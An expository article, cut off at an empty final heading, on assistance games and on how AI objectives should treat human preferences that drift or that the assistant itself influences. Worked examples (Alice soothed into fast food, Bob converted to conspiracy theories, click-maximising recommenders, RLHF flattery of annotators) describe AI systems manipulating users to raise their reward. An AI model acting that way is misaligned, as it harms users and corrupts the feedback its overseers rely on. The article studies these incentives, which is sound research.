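# Changing and influenceable human rewards in assistance games

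## Assistance games and the assumption that the human's reward is fixed

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system working together towards the person's goals. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the AI system has to work it out from what the person does. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and both names remain in use. In its standard form, the person's goals stay the same throughout the game. Real people change their minds, and an assistant that talks to someone every day, or chooses what they read, can be one of the causes. When a person's preferences change, it is unclear which of them the assistant ought to serve and how far it may go in shaping them.

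### The game

An assistance game extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a decision-maker acting over time. An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the decision-maker, the probability of each next state after each action, and a numerical reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon, which is the number of steps that count.

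A Markov decision process (MDP) takes the reward function as given, but designers often specify the wrong one. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, for example, does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids this by inferring the reward a person seems to be pursuing from their behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with using IRL directly. A robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the inferred reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help the person get coffee. IRL also assumes that the person acts like an expert whom no one is watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it.

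Their remedy is a game for two players, a human H and a robot R (the assistant), with these parts:

- a set of world states s, which both players see;
- two sets of actions, one for the human (a_H) and one for the assistant (a_R);
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of the next state given the current one and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and one shared reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ);
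- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), which both players know, and a discount factor γ for later rewards.

The game starts with a single random draw of the initial state and θ together. Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the assistant both observe the state and act. Both then receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) and see each other's action, and the game moves to the next state.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach. In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make office supplies, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. If θ = 0.49 and the person considered only her own move, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would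 respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is therefore her best first move, as it is for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92. Her teaching and the robot's learning don't have to be programmed in, because both follow from maximising a shared reward that only she can see.

### Where the reward stands still

The definition in the 2016 paper describes Θ as a set of "static reward parameters". The transition rule T takes a state and two actions and returns a new state, without taking in θ or changing it. To the assistant, θ is a hidden part of the game's state, and the only part that never changes. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), keeps this assumption and lists changing preferences among the topics for later work.

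Because θ never moves, evidence about it never goes stale. After each human action the assistant multiplies its belief in every candidate θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have acted so:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(a_H | θ, situation)

Suppose θ can take two values, a preference for tea and a preference for coffee. The assistant starts at even odds and assumes that people pick the drink they prefer nine times in ten. After ten days of tea, the odds are 9¹⁰ to one in favor of tea, or roughly 3.5 billion to one. If the person then switches permanently to coffee, it takes ten days of coffee to bring the odds back to even, and until then the assistant attributes each cup to a mistake. A model in which θ could change would include a step that the static game lacks, moving some probability between observations from each value of θ to the values it might have changed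 into.

The assumption also makes the game much easier to solve. Cooperative problems in which several players hold private information are extremely hard in general, and known algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. Their proof requires the human's only private information to be the θ she observes at the start, so it would not apply to a person who privately received a new θ at each step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues used the fact that the human has full information to achieve a further exponential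 reduction in computation.

Later versions of the assistance game also draw the reward parameter θ only once. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on solving larger assistance games, draws θ with the first state. In a coding task, θ might be the set of tests that the program should pass. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) does the same. This simplification is reasonable for an afternoon of programming. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ differ from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before play, so the assistant's actions cannot change it.

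Another reason to keep the assumption is statistical. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour even when the reward is constant. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most earlier methods assume static rewards and that, if rewards may vary over time, the ambiguity can arise again at every step. An analyst who lets θ change freely can explain any sequence of choices, and so learns nothing from it. A usable model of changing preferences therefore has to restrict how they change.

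### Four histories behind one request

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant, because of health problems, to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The two messages contradict each other, and at least four different histories could have produced them.

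Alice's priorities, and therefore θ, may have changed without any influence from the assistant. A year after her illness, other things may matter more to her. In that case, her first request was accurate when she made it but is now out of date.

Or θ may have been the same all along, and months of salad have taught her that she values the pleasure of eating more than she had supposed. In that case, the second message is better evidence about the same θ. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation between people and machines, cites Stuart Russell for the point that people may lack adequate conscious access to their own preferences. The standard assistance game rules this out because the human observes θ before she acts. Hadfield-Menell relaxes this assumption in one chapter of his thesis, where a robot helps a person choose among options while she is still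 learning how much she values them. Her behaviour changes as she learns, even though her objective is fixed.

A change in Alice's beliefs or hunger would look the same as a change in her reward. Perhaps a doctor has told her that fast food had nothing to do with her symptoms, or perhaps she skipped dinner, but she still weighs health against pleasure as she always did. Carroll and colleagues discuss someone who does not want breakfast because she has just eaten it, and are inclined not to call this a change of reward. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because methods that learn rewards from behaviour include in the learned reward whatever else affects the behaviour. Such a method may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. A modeller could move hunger out of θ and into the world state, but both players in an assistance game see the world state, and an assistant cannot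 see hunger. If beliefs are moved out of θ, the assistant's objective must not reward it for misleading Alice. One option is to score outcomes as she would if she had correct beliefs, but this already involves a judgement about what serving her means.

In the remaining history, the assistant causes the change in Alice's preferences. Carroll and colleagues suppose that its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that in training it found that soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice now eats fast food without guilt and is content with how the assistant has treated her, though her original self might be horrified. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if interacting with a system helps to construct people's preferences, then counting satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system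 that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want. But influence need not be wrong. A good doctor who talked Alice out of a groundless fear would also change what she asks for. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change from permissible preference change, and both from manipulation.

Each history calls for a different response. If Alice has drifted, the assistant should follow the new request. If she has learned something about herself, it should give the later message more weight without discarding the earlier one. If she is hungry late at night, it has reason to check with her before overriding an instruction she gave for such moments. If the assistant's soothing produced the request, her contentment is weak evidence that the assistant has served her well. An assistant that models Alice only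 as fully informed and with a fixed θ can explain all four histories only as noise in her choices.

### Russell on machines that change their users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of both the 2016 and the 2024 paper, had described the assistant's part in such changes in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. He considers the algorithms that select content on social media, which are designed to maximise the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell writes that a better solution than supplying what the user already likes is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because the algorithm can then show her items that she is likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm treats the user's mind as part of the environment it can modify to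 increase its reward, and it doesn't need much intelligence to do this.

Russell infers what a successful optimiser would do from the objective it is given. He also attributes large political consequences to this behaviour, including the resurgence of fascism. Those claims need separate evidence, but the inference does not depend on them. It requires only that preferences can change, that some are easier to satisfy than others, and that the system is scored on how well it satisfies preferences after they have changed.

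In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell restates his proposal for beneficial machines as three principles: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. An assistance game formalises these principles. If the machine can change human preferences, however, the first principle does not specify which preferences it should realise, and the machine partly shapes the behaviour that the third principle relies on. Russell defines "preferences" very broadly, to cover everything a person might care about arbitrarily far into the future, which could include wishes about how their own tastes develop. This helps only if such a comprehensive set of preferences exists at some moment and remains authoritative afterwards.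 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that advocates of the preference-based approach, including Russell, count preference change among its unsolved problems.

### A decision process in which the reward moves

To state these problems exactly, Carroll and colleagues define the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set Θ of reward parameters, a set of actions A for the AI system, a family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′) with one member for each θ, and the transition rule

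T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The static game has no such joint transition, in which the system's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. The paper defines θ as the person's whole cognitive state so far as it bears on evaluation, including beliefs and emotions, and does not try to settle which of these count as preferences. It treats a person's reward function at a given time as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her evaluations at that time, and the same method would be unlikely to give the same result if applied to one person 80 years apart.

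Some invented numbers for Alice show how the definitions work. Let θ have two values, worried and at ease, and let Alice start out worried. At each of five steps the assistant either leaves her alone or reassures her and orders a burger. Reassurance makes her at ease from the next step on, permanently; left alone, she stays as she is. By the worried θ, a step of being left alone is worth 1 and a step of reassurance −2. By the at-ease θ, the values are 0 and 2. The totals for two policies depend on whose standard applies:

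| θ that scores each step | Always leave her alone | Always reassure her |
|---|---|---|
| Worried, throughout | 5 | −10 |
| At ease, throughout | 0 | 10 |
| Whichever she has at that step | 5 | 6 |

A policy is optimal with respect to a given θ if it has the highest expected total reward when that θ is used to score every step, even steps at which the person has a different θ. The optimal policy for worried Alice is to leave her alone, and for at-ease Alice it is to reassure her constantly. No policy is optimal for both. Carroll and colleagues use the term normative ambiguity for cases like this, in which no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. A change in θ does not create ambiguity by itself. If the same policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach, the assistant can follow it however often her θ changes.

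When the selves disagree, the designer's objective has to specify which θ evaluates each step, and the table shows that this choice can reverse the ranking. The ordinary objective, the sum of R(s, a, s′) over the horizon, doesn't specify this. The omission is easy to miss because the objective comes from a setting with only one θ. When developers apply it to people who change, some θ still evaluates each step, and which one depends on training details such as when they collected people's judgements.

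The old framework can accommodate a changing θ if one counts θ as part of the state and writes a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any objective defined on whole histories, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies, provided each state includes the history so far and the reward arrives at the end. However, the designer must still choose the objective before building that MDP. The most obvious way of putting θ into the state scores each step by the θ of that step, which is the bottom row of the table and a substantive choice among several.

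The remaining definitions concern influence. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can do nothing, and they call the policy of always doing nothing the inaction policy. It is hard to say what counts as doing nothing for an assistant already in daily use. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … that the inaction policy produces. A policy influences the reward if it produces any other distribution, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the reward. In Alice's case, the natural evolution is that she stays worried. Scoring by the worried θ creates no influence incentive, since the best policy leaves her alone. Scoring by whichever θ she has at the time does create one, because reassurance scores −2 at the first step and 2 at each of the other four, and no other policy reaches that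 total of 6.

Under these definitions, drift does not count as influence. If Alice would have lost interest in her diet anyway, an assistant that left that change alone would not have influenced her reward, but one that kept her worried would have. The definitions are neutral on whether influence is good, so both a successful tutor and a swindler count as influencing someone.

### The human as player and as environment

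Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows the person's possible reward functions and the rule by which she moves between them. An assistant in an assistance game lacks this knowledge and improves by acquiring it. In a normatively ambiguous DR-MDP, the assistant already has this knowledge, so learning more would not resolve the disagreement between worried and at-ease Alice.

A DR-MDP also has only one set of actions, the system's, and whatever Alice says or does is part of the transition rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had objected to the same modelling choice in earlier work on assistance, because a model in which the human is part of the environment cannot represent her reasons to teach. When the assistant can change her, she also has reasons to protect herself. Alice's first request looks like an attempt to do so, since she expects to weaken and tries to bind the assistant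 in advance. If she noticed that the assistant soothed her every time she mentioned her health, she might stop mentioning it. A DR-MDP can include such behaviour as a fixed pattern, but it cannot represent Alice choosing it based on the assistant's policy.

A game in which the human acts and her reward parameter θ changes is easy to define, with the transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a_H, a_R). It is harder to say who the human player is. In the 2016 game, a single θ defines the payoff both players share, and the human accepts a small loss while teaching because she will judge the later gain by the same θ. If θ can change, the Alice who forbids fast food and the Alice who orders it can want opposite things from the same assistant. The two players then have a common reward only after someone decides which Alice's reward to use.

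## Following preferences that change on their own

When a person's preferences change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, the obvious reward to use is her current one, since her past θ is out of date and her future θ is unknown. On this view, handling change is a tracking problem in which the assistant keeps estimating her current θ and acts on the latest estimate.

### Estimating a moving θ

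A tracking assistant adds a transition model to the static update. This gives the probability that θ moves from one value to another between steps. At every step the assistant first lets its old belief drift and then corrects the result in the light of what the person does:

predicted belief in θ′ = Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ) × old belief in θ

new belief in θ′ ∝ P(a_H | θ′, situation) × predicted belief in θ′

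If θ can never move, the first line changes nothing and the rule reduces to the static one.

Suppose the person from the earlier example, who prefers either tea or coffee, gives a daily signal that matches her preference only 80% of the time. After five tea signals, a static assistant that starts at even odds reaches odds of 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1 in favor of tea. It then needs six coffee signals before it considers coffee more likely.

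A second assistant also starts at even odds but assumes a 10% chance that the preference switches at each step. If its belief in tea is p, its predicted belief for the next step is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. Five tea signals raise its belief to 96%, and more tea signals would never raise it past 96.5%, because the possibility of a switch adds some doubt at every step. After the five tea signals, one coffee signal lowers the belief to 63%, and a second lowers it to 27%. The table adds a third assistant, which assumes a 1% chance of a switch at each step.

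| Signals so far | Belief in tea, static | 1% chance of a switch | 10% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tea | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% |
| then one coffee | 99.6% | 95% | 63% |
| two coffee | 98% | 79% | 27% |
| three coffee | 94% | 47% | 11% |
| four coffee | 80% | 18% | 5% |
| five coffee | 50% | 6% | 4% |
| six coffee | 20% | 2% | 4% |

An assistant that adapts faster is also more easily misled by wrong signals. Any two signals in a row have a 4% chance of both being wrong. When that happens with a tea drinker whose preference hasn't changed, the fastest assistant starts bringing her coffee, while the other two keep bringing tea. Which assistant serves her best depends on how often her preference changes, which a designer has to learn from data or assume.

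Roboticists already build such trackers. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick, where θ is the task the person has in mind. The robot keeps a weighted list of guesses about θ, and a language model proposes new ones as the scene changes. For example, it can add "put food in the oven" once the oven is open. Earlier systems are a special case in which the list is fixed at the start and only the weights change. In a study with 12 participants, the method reduced the time people spent steering and raised their satisfaction. But what changes here is mostly the next subtask, and someone making a snack may want the same snack throughout.

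Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, study people who switch recipes halfway through cooking. The robot must decide which of the person's past actions are still evidence of their current goal. Chopped vegetables suit both a salad and a stew, so the chopping may still be informative after a switch, but a simple filter discounts all old evidence equally. Their robot instead tracks several subsets of the person's past actions and infers a switch when none of them fits any recipe it knows. It then looks for earlier actions that could belong with the latest one. With up to 30 recipes, this method outperformed a recursive Bayesian filter and two methods built for fixed goals. The robot can still miss a switch if the person's actions remain consistent with the old recipe. It also does the tasks that many recipes share, leaving the person the actions that reveal their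 goal, which influences what they do next but not what they want to cook.

### Actions that outlast the preference

Serving the current θ is enough only if the effects of each action end before θ changes. If someone has a 10% chance each day of switching between preferring tea and preferring coffee, and is known to prefer tea today, she has a 66% chance of preferring it in five days and a 55% chance in ten. The assistant can safely pour her a cup of tea now, but before cancelling her coffee delivery for a year, it has to consider the preferences she is likely to have during that year. It seems natural to expect that the faster her preferences change, the more reluctant the assistant will be to do anything irreversible.

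Mayer's (2024) MIT thesis, *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, studied toy assistance games with two or four locations. The goal moved between locations, and the robot could permanently remove routes between them. When the human acted at random or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often, but it rarely took any when the human acted optimally.

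A possible explanation is that an open route has value only if the human will use it at the right time, as an optimal human would. If the human is unreliable and the robot's information about the goal soon becomes outdated, keeping the route open may be worth little. Results from two or four locations are weak evidence about larger systems, but they show that modelling preferences as changeable does not by itself make an assistant cautious.

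### People who are still finding out what they like

A person may switch from tea to coffee without any change in θ, perhaps because she tried good coffee for the first time last week. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who is still learning what she likes. In a standard multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several options, each with its own unknown average payoff, and must balance trying new options against using the best one so far. In the assistive version, the human requests an option, the robot sees the request and picks an option, possibly a different one, and only the human sees the payoff. The average payoffs never change. The usual measure of failure is regret, the difference between what the best option would have earned on average and what the pair's choices earned.

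If the human already knows what she likes and only occasionally makes a mistake, a robot that always picks her most frequent request has a total expected regret that stays below a fixed bound however long the game lasts. But if she is still learning, and always requests whatever has worked best so far, the same robot can keep her from discovering what she likes most. Suppose her first cup of coffee is bad. She asks for tea, the robot brings tea, and neither finds out that she would usually enjoy coffee more. Chan and colleagues prove that in some games this happens with positive probability, so expected regret grows in proportion to time. They fix this with a robot that occasionally serves every option, at a declining rate, and otherwise follows her most frequent request. This works if she requests the option with the best record more often than any other.

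A person who learns well alone is not always the easiest to help. For example, a person might use a simple strategy of repeating a request after a good result and switching at random after a bad one. A person using this strategy alone never settles on the best option. But a robot can tell from each request whether the last result was good, so with payoffs of 0 or 1 it can work out everything the human has seen and play optimally for her. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this strategy with a robot's help had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help.

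The simulations also tested robots that assumed a human already knew her preferences when she was still learning them. These robots did more harm than good for every learning strategy but one. One simulated human usually chose the option with the best record and otherwise picked at random. A robot with the right model of her raised her total reward by 2.13, while a robot that assumed she already knew her preferences lowered it by 3.95. The simulated humans were short programs, which Chan and colleagues count as a significant limitation. Assuming the wrong kind of learner often did harm too, so the results depend on knowing how real people learn.

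In one variant, the robot had to choose between acting and letting the human act. The trained robot first offered her a range of options, then watched what she picked, and finally kept to its best guess of her preferences. The first phase changes what she will ask for later. In a DR-MDP where θ includes beliefs, this change would count as influence, though few people would object to it. An assistant that only tracked her requests would have no reason to offer her something she had never tried.

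An assistant that watches without choosing what the person gets can learn less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone whose average regret shrinks towards zero. The person's favourite option is easy to find. If the observer always guesses that her latest choice is the best one, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's regret. The rest of her preferences may stay hidden. If she has ordered tea every day, she may dislike coffee or be indifferent between the two. The observer cannot tell which from her orders, but needs to know if the tea runs out.

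A person's mistakes make her preferences easier to infer. Suppose she picks each option with a probability that rises exponentially with her estimate of its reward, and her estimates converge on the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows how strongly her choices respond to her estimates can eventually infer how much she values each option relative to the others from how often she picks it. They note that real people do not fit the model exactly.

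Both models of learning hold θ fixed while behaviour changes, whereas a tracker treats the same change as a change in θ. To tell learning from a change in θ, an assistant needs to know what happened to the person between the old behaviour and the new, such as whether she tasted coffee for the first time.

### A guarantee for preferences fixed in advance

A tracker's performance is limited by the accuracy of its transition model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies an online assistance game that doesn't need such a model. Nature chooses an arbitrary sequence of preferences θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᵀ⁾ before play begins. In each of T rounds, the human sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant observes. The assistant does not have to forecast θ, because the human can signal a new θ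 in every round, but the two must learn a shared code for these signals. For example, if she can put her cup on the left or the right of the table, they must settle which side means tea.

Their benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight: one rule that turns preferences into human actions and another that turns human actions into responses. Assistance regret is the shortfall against a fraction α of what that pair would have earned:

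assistance regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward actually earned)

The main theorems set α to 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, because the best code is hard to find. With k signals, the assistant can use at most k responses, and each response satisfies some preferences and not others. Choosing the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences is a version of the maximum coverage problem. A greedy method repeatedly adds the response that satisfies the most preferences not yet satisfied. Each addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage, so after k additions the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, and therefore less than 1/e, of the best possible coverage.

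In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that no efficient method can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* turns any coverage problem into an assistance game with the same optimal value, so the limit also applies to learning, under the slightly stronger assumption that RP ≠ NP. The fraction is a worst case for large games. With two signals and two drinks, the assistant has only four possible policies and could check them all. In a large game where the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the assistant is guaranteed only an average that approaches 0.57.

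How fast the average approaches that level depends on how the players coordinate. The human works out what a single planner controlling both players would do, and plays her half of that plan. She should change her plan rarely, because the assistant learns separately how to respond to each of her actions and needs time to do so. Total regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that maps sequences of her actions to assistant policies, she can tell the assistant each new policy instead of waiting for it to discover the policy. The rate then improves to T^(1/2), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, and halving the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds.

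These theorems make a strong assumption about the human, who has to run a specific learning algorithm. They also assume the rounds are separate, so no action in one round limits what the players can do in the next. Their most important condition here is that the sequence of preferences is fixed before anyone acts.

### Preferences that respond to the assistant

Suppose that nature may instead choose each preference after seeing all earlier play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that with N preferences (at least three) and only N − 1 human signals, there are games in which every pair of learning algorithms has an expected regret of at least

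(N − 2)/(2N) × T

This is regret against the full reward of the best pair, with α = 1. For N = 3 it comes to T/6.

The proof uses a guessing game. The human's action serves only as a signal, and both players earn 1 if the assistant names her current preference and 0 otherwise. In hindsight, some preference came up in at most T/N rounds. A code that omits this preference and assigns each of the others its own signal is right in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds.

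During play the human and the assistant do worse because, given the history, they randomise independently. Suppose the assistant would correctly name each of the first N − 1 preferences with probability above one half. Then each of these preferences has a signal to which the assistant responds by naming it more than half the time. These signals must all be different, since two such probabilities for the same signal would add up to more than 1. All N − 1 signals are therefore taken, and whichever one the human sends, the assistant names the last preference less than half the time. So in every round nature can choose a preference that the assistant has at most an even chance of naming. The best code would have been right in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds, so the players' expected shortfall is at least (N − 2)/(2N) per round. With three preferences and 300 rounds, the best code would have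 been right at least 200 times, and the players can expect to be right at most 150 times.

The earlier guarantee uses a weaker standard than this negative result does, since it requires only 63% of the hindsight score. For N = 3, the hindsight score is 2/3 per round, so earning one half per round would exceed the required 0.42. The argument behind the negative result rules out the weaker standard only when N is at least 5. It also assumes the human has fewer signals than preferences, and people who can talk have a great many signals.

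More importantly, the proof relies on an adversary that picks whichever preference the assistant is worst at recognising. People whose tastes change in response to an assistant don't do this. For example, someone who comes to like tea because the assistant keeps serving it has become easier to help. The lower bound therefore doesn't show that assistants must fail with people they influence. The positive guarantee doesn't cover such people either, because their preferences depend on what happened earlier in the game.

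Even a guarantee that did cover them would need a different measure. Suppose a person starts out loving tea and would get a reward of 1 a day from it for as long as the assistant served it. One cup of coffee, worth 0 to her on the first day, would permanently change her preferences, so that she would get 0.4 a day from coffee and nothing from tea. If the assistant serves coffee for 100 days, the total reward is 39.6. The assistant's regret is zero when measured on the preferences she actually had, because always serving tea to that sequence of preferences would have given a total of only 1. But if the assistant had served tea every day, she would have kept loving tea and the total would have been 100.

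Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identified this flaw in the standard definition of regret. Standard regret compares the player's result with what different actions would have produced if the environment had still reacted to the original ones. An algorithm can therefore achieve low regret by causing the environment to make every alternative look bad. Arora et al. proposed policy regret, which is calculated as if the environment had reacted to the alternative actions instead. In the coffee example, policy regret is 60.4.

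Policy regret is harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues show that no algorithm can keep it low against every reactive environment, because the first move may determine everything that follows, as the first cup of coffee does. If the environment's responses depend only on a limited number of recent moves, an algorithm can repeat each action for a block of rounds, long enough for the effects of earlier actions to fade. When the player chooses among a fixed set of options, policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than about T^(2/3). An assistant could use this method to learn about tastes that recover, but not about tastes that one action changes permanently.

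Further guarantees are possible when tastes change in a known way. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) considers users who grow fonder of what they have chosen before, with recent choices counting more. If their memory is short enough relative to the length of the interaction, a recommender's regret against nearly every fixed mix of items can grow more slowly than the number of rounds. However, this regret is measured in the recommender's reward, which it earns partly by changing the users' tastes.

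Policy regret also scores each course of action by the preferences it produces. If we swap the numbers in the coffee example, so that she gets 0.4 a day as a tea lover and 1 a day as a coffee drinker, always serving tea gives a total reward of 40 and always serving coffee gives 99. An assistant that minimises policy regret therefore has an incentive to turn her into a coffee drinker on the first day.

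## Serving the preferences people hold at the time or end up with

An assistant that turns a tea drinker into a coffee drinker, because she will enjoy her cups more afterwards, is following a standard that sounds reasonable: make each day go well for the person who lives through it. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. It scores each step by the θ the person has at that step. An alternative is final reward, which scores every step by the θ she has at the end. If R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) is what step t is worth by a given θ, the two objectives over a horizon of H steps are

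real-time reward = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

final reward = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

where θ_H is the θ that the last step leaves her with.

### The present self and the self who looks back

The argument for real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that time, is that those are the preferences she has when she lives through it. Suppose a man wanted to be a monk at twenty and is happily married at forty. An assistant that scored his life at forty by what he wanted at twenty would count happy years as failures. Real-time reward lets people change without penalty and gives every period of a life the same weight. It also relies on judgements that people are well placed to make, since it is easier to say how something is going now than how one would feel about it with different preferences.

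Many recommender systems already work roughly this way. Some use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to increase its total reward. These systems count each click or other sign of engagement as reward. Each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, so Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system in effect maximises real-time reward.

Final reward is also appealing, because judgements made at the time are often poor. Suppose a beginner takes twenty violin lessons and finds each one unpleasant, valuing it at −3. She comes to love the instrument only after the last lesson, and then values each lesson at 1. For the lessons alone, real-time reward is −60 and final reward is 20. She now knows how things turned out and understands what the lessons were for, so there is a good case for letting her decide at this point whether they were worthwhile. In 2019,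 the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, under which a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by her own judgement.

Carroll and colleagues compare final reward with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots in which readers compare complete answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The readers judge each answer after it has affected them, so a system can gain by winning them over with flattery or an authoritative tone, or by leaving things out. Carroll and colleagues concede that the comparison is a stretch, because it treats every word as a step that might change the reader's mind. The readers are also often paid annotators, in which case the system has an incentive to influence the annotators, and the eventual user only indirectly.

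### Putting θ in the state

Designers can count θ as part of the state. A single, fixed reward function then takes (s, θ) before the action and (s′, θ′) after it, and all the standard theory applies. This may seem to save designers from choosing between these objectives.

The function receives two values of θ at every step, and they may differ. A designer who scores the step by the earlier value by default has adopted real-time reward without justifying it. Unless the argument specifies how the function should use the two values, the choice remains open.

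Either objective can be written as an MDP. For real-time reward, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the state needs to include only the current θ. For final reward, the state can keep a running total, for each θ, of the reward that θ assigns to the steps so far, and the process can give the total for the person's final θ as reward at the end. For the violin student, the optimal policy includes the lessons in one of these MDPs but not in the other, though both describe the same student.

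A reward function that evaluates each step only by the θ held at that step also leaves out some opinions people have. Someone can object today to being happily deceived next year, even though she would not object then. In a DR-MDP, her present θ also evaluates next year's steps, so the model can represent this objection. A designer could instead add a penalty to the single reward function for moving her from one θ to another. But someone would have to choose the size of the penalty, and a long enough period of later satisfaction could outweigh any fixed amount.

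### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues show what real-time reward can recommend with the example of Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step on, and a step of doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. He starts out with that outlook, and his two selves value the system's actions as follows:

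| Action | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

If the system does nothing for H steps, Bob stays as he is and the total is 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, original Bob scores the first step at −100 and converted Bob scores each of the remaining H − 1 steps at 100, so the real-time total is 100H − 200. Under final reward, converted Bob scores the first step as well, so the total is 100H.

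| Steps | Inaction, either objective | Constant influence, real-time reward | Constant influence, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob is the best policy when the interaction lasts at least three steps. Waiting to convert him would only shorten the period of high reward. If the system later stopped showing him conspiracy theories, he would return to his original outlook, but converted Bob rates a step without them at −100, so continuing gives more reward even when one step remains. Before his conversion, Bob would have rated ten steps of this at −1,000, compared with 100 for being left alone.

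Final reward favours conversion even when there is only one step, because it ignores original Bob's objection, which real-time reward counts once. A late change is also more valuable under final reward, because it rescores everything that came before. For example, a system might have no conspiracy theories to show but have an action that leaves Bob pleased with his whole past, so that he values every step at 20 whatever happened in it. If the system does nothing for nine steps and uses this action on the tenth, it raises its final reward from 100 to 200. Its real-time reward would not increase, because the change comes too late.

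The single standpoint that makes final reward attractive is also less useful than it looks, because it holds only within one course of events. Different policies can leave the person with different final preferences. When the system compares 1,000 with 100, the first number reflects converted Bob's preferences and the second reflects original Bob's. Paul and Sunstein's test has the same weakness, since a nudge can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it.

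### Long horizons

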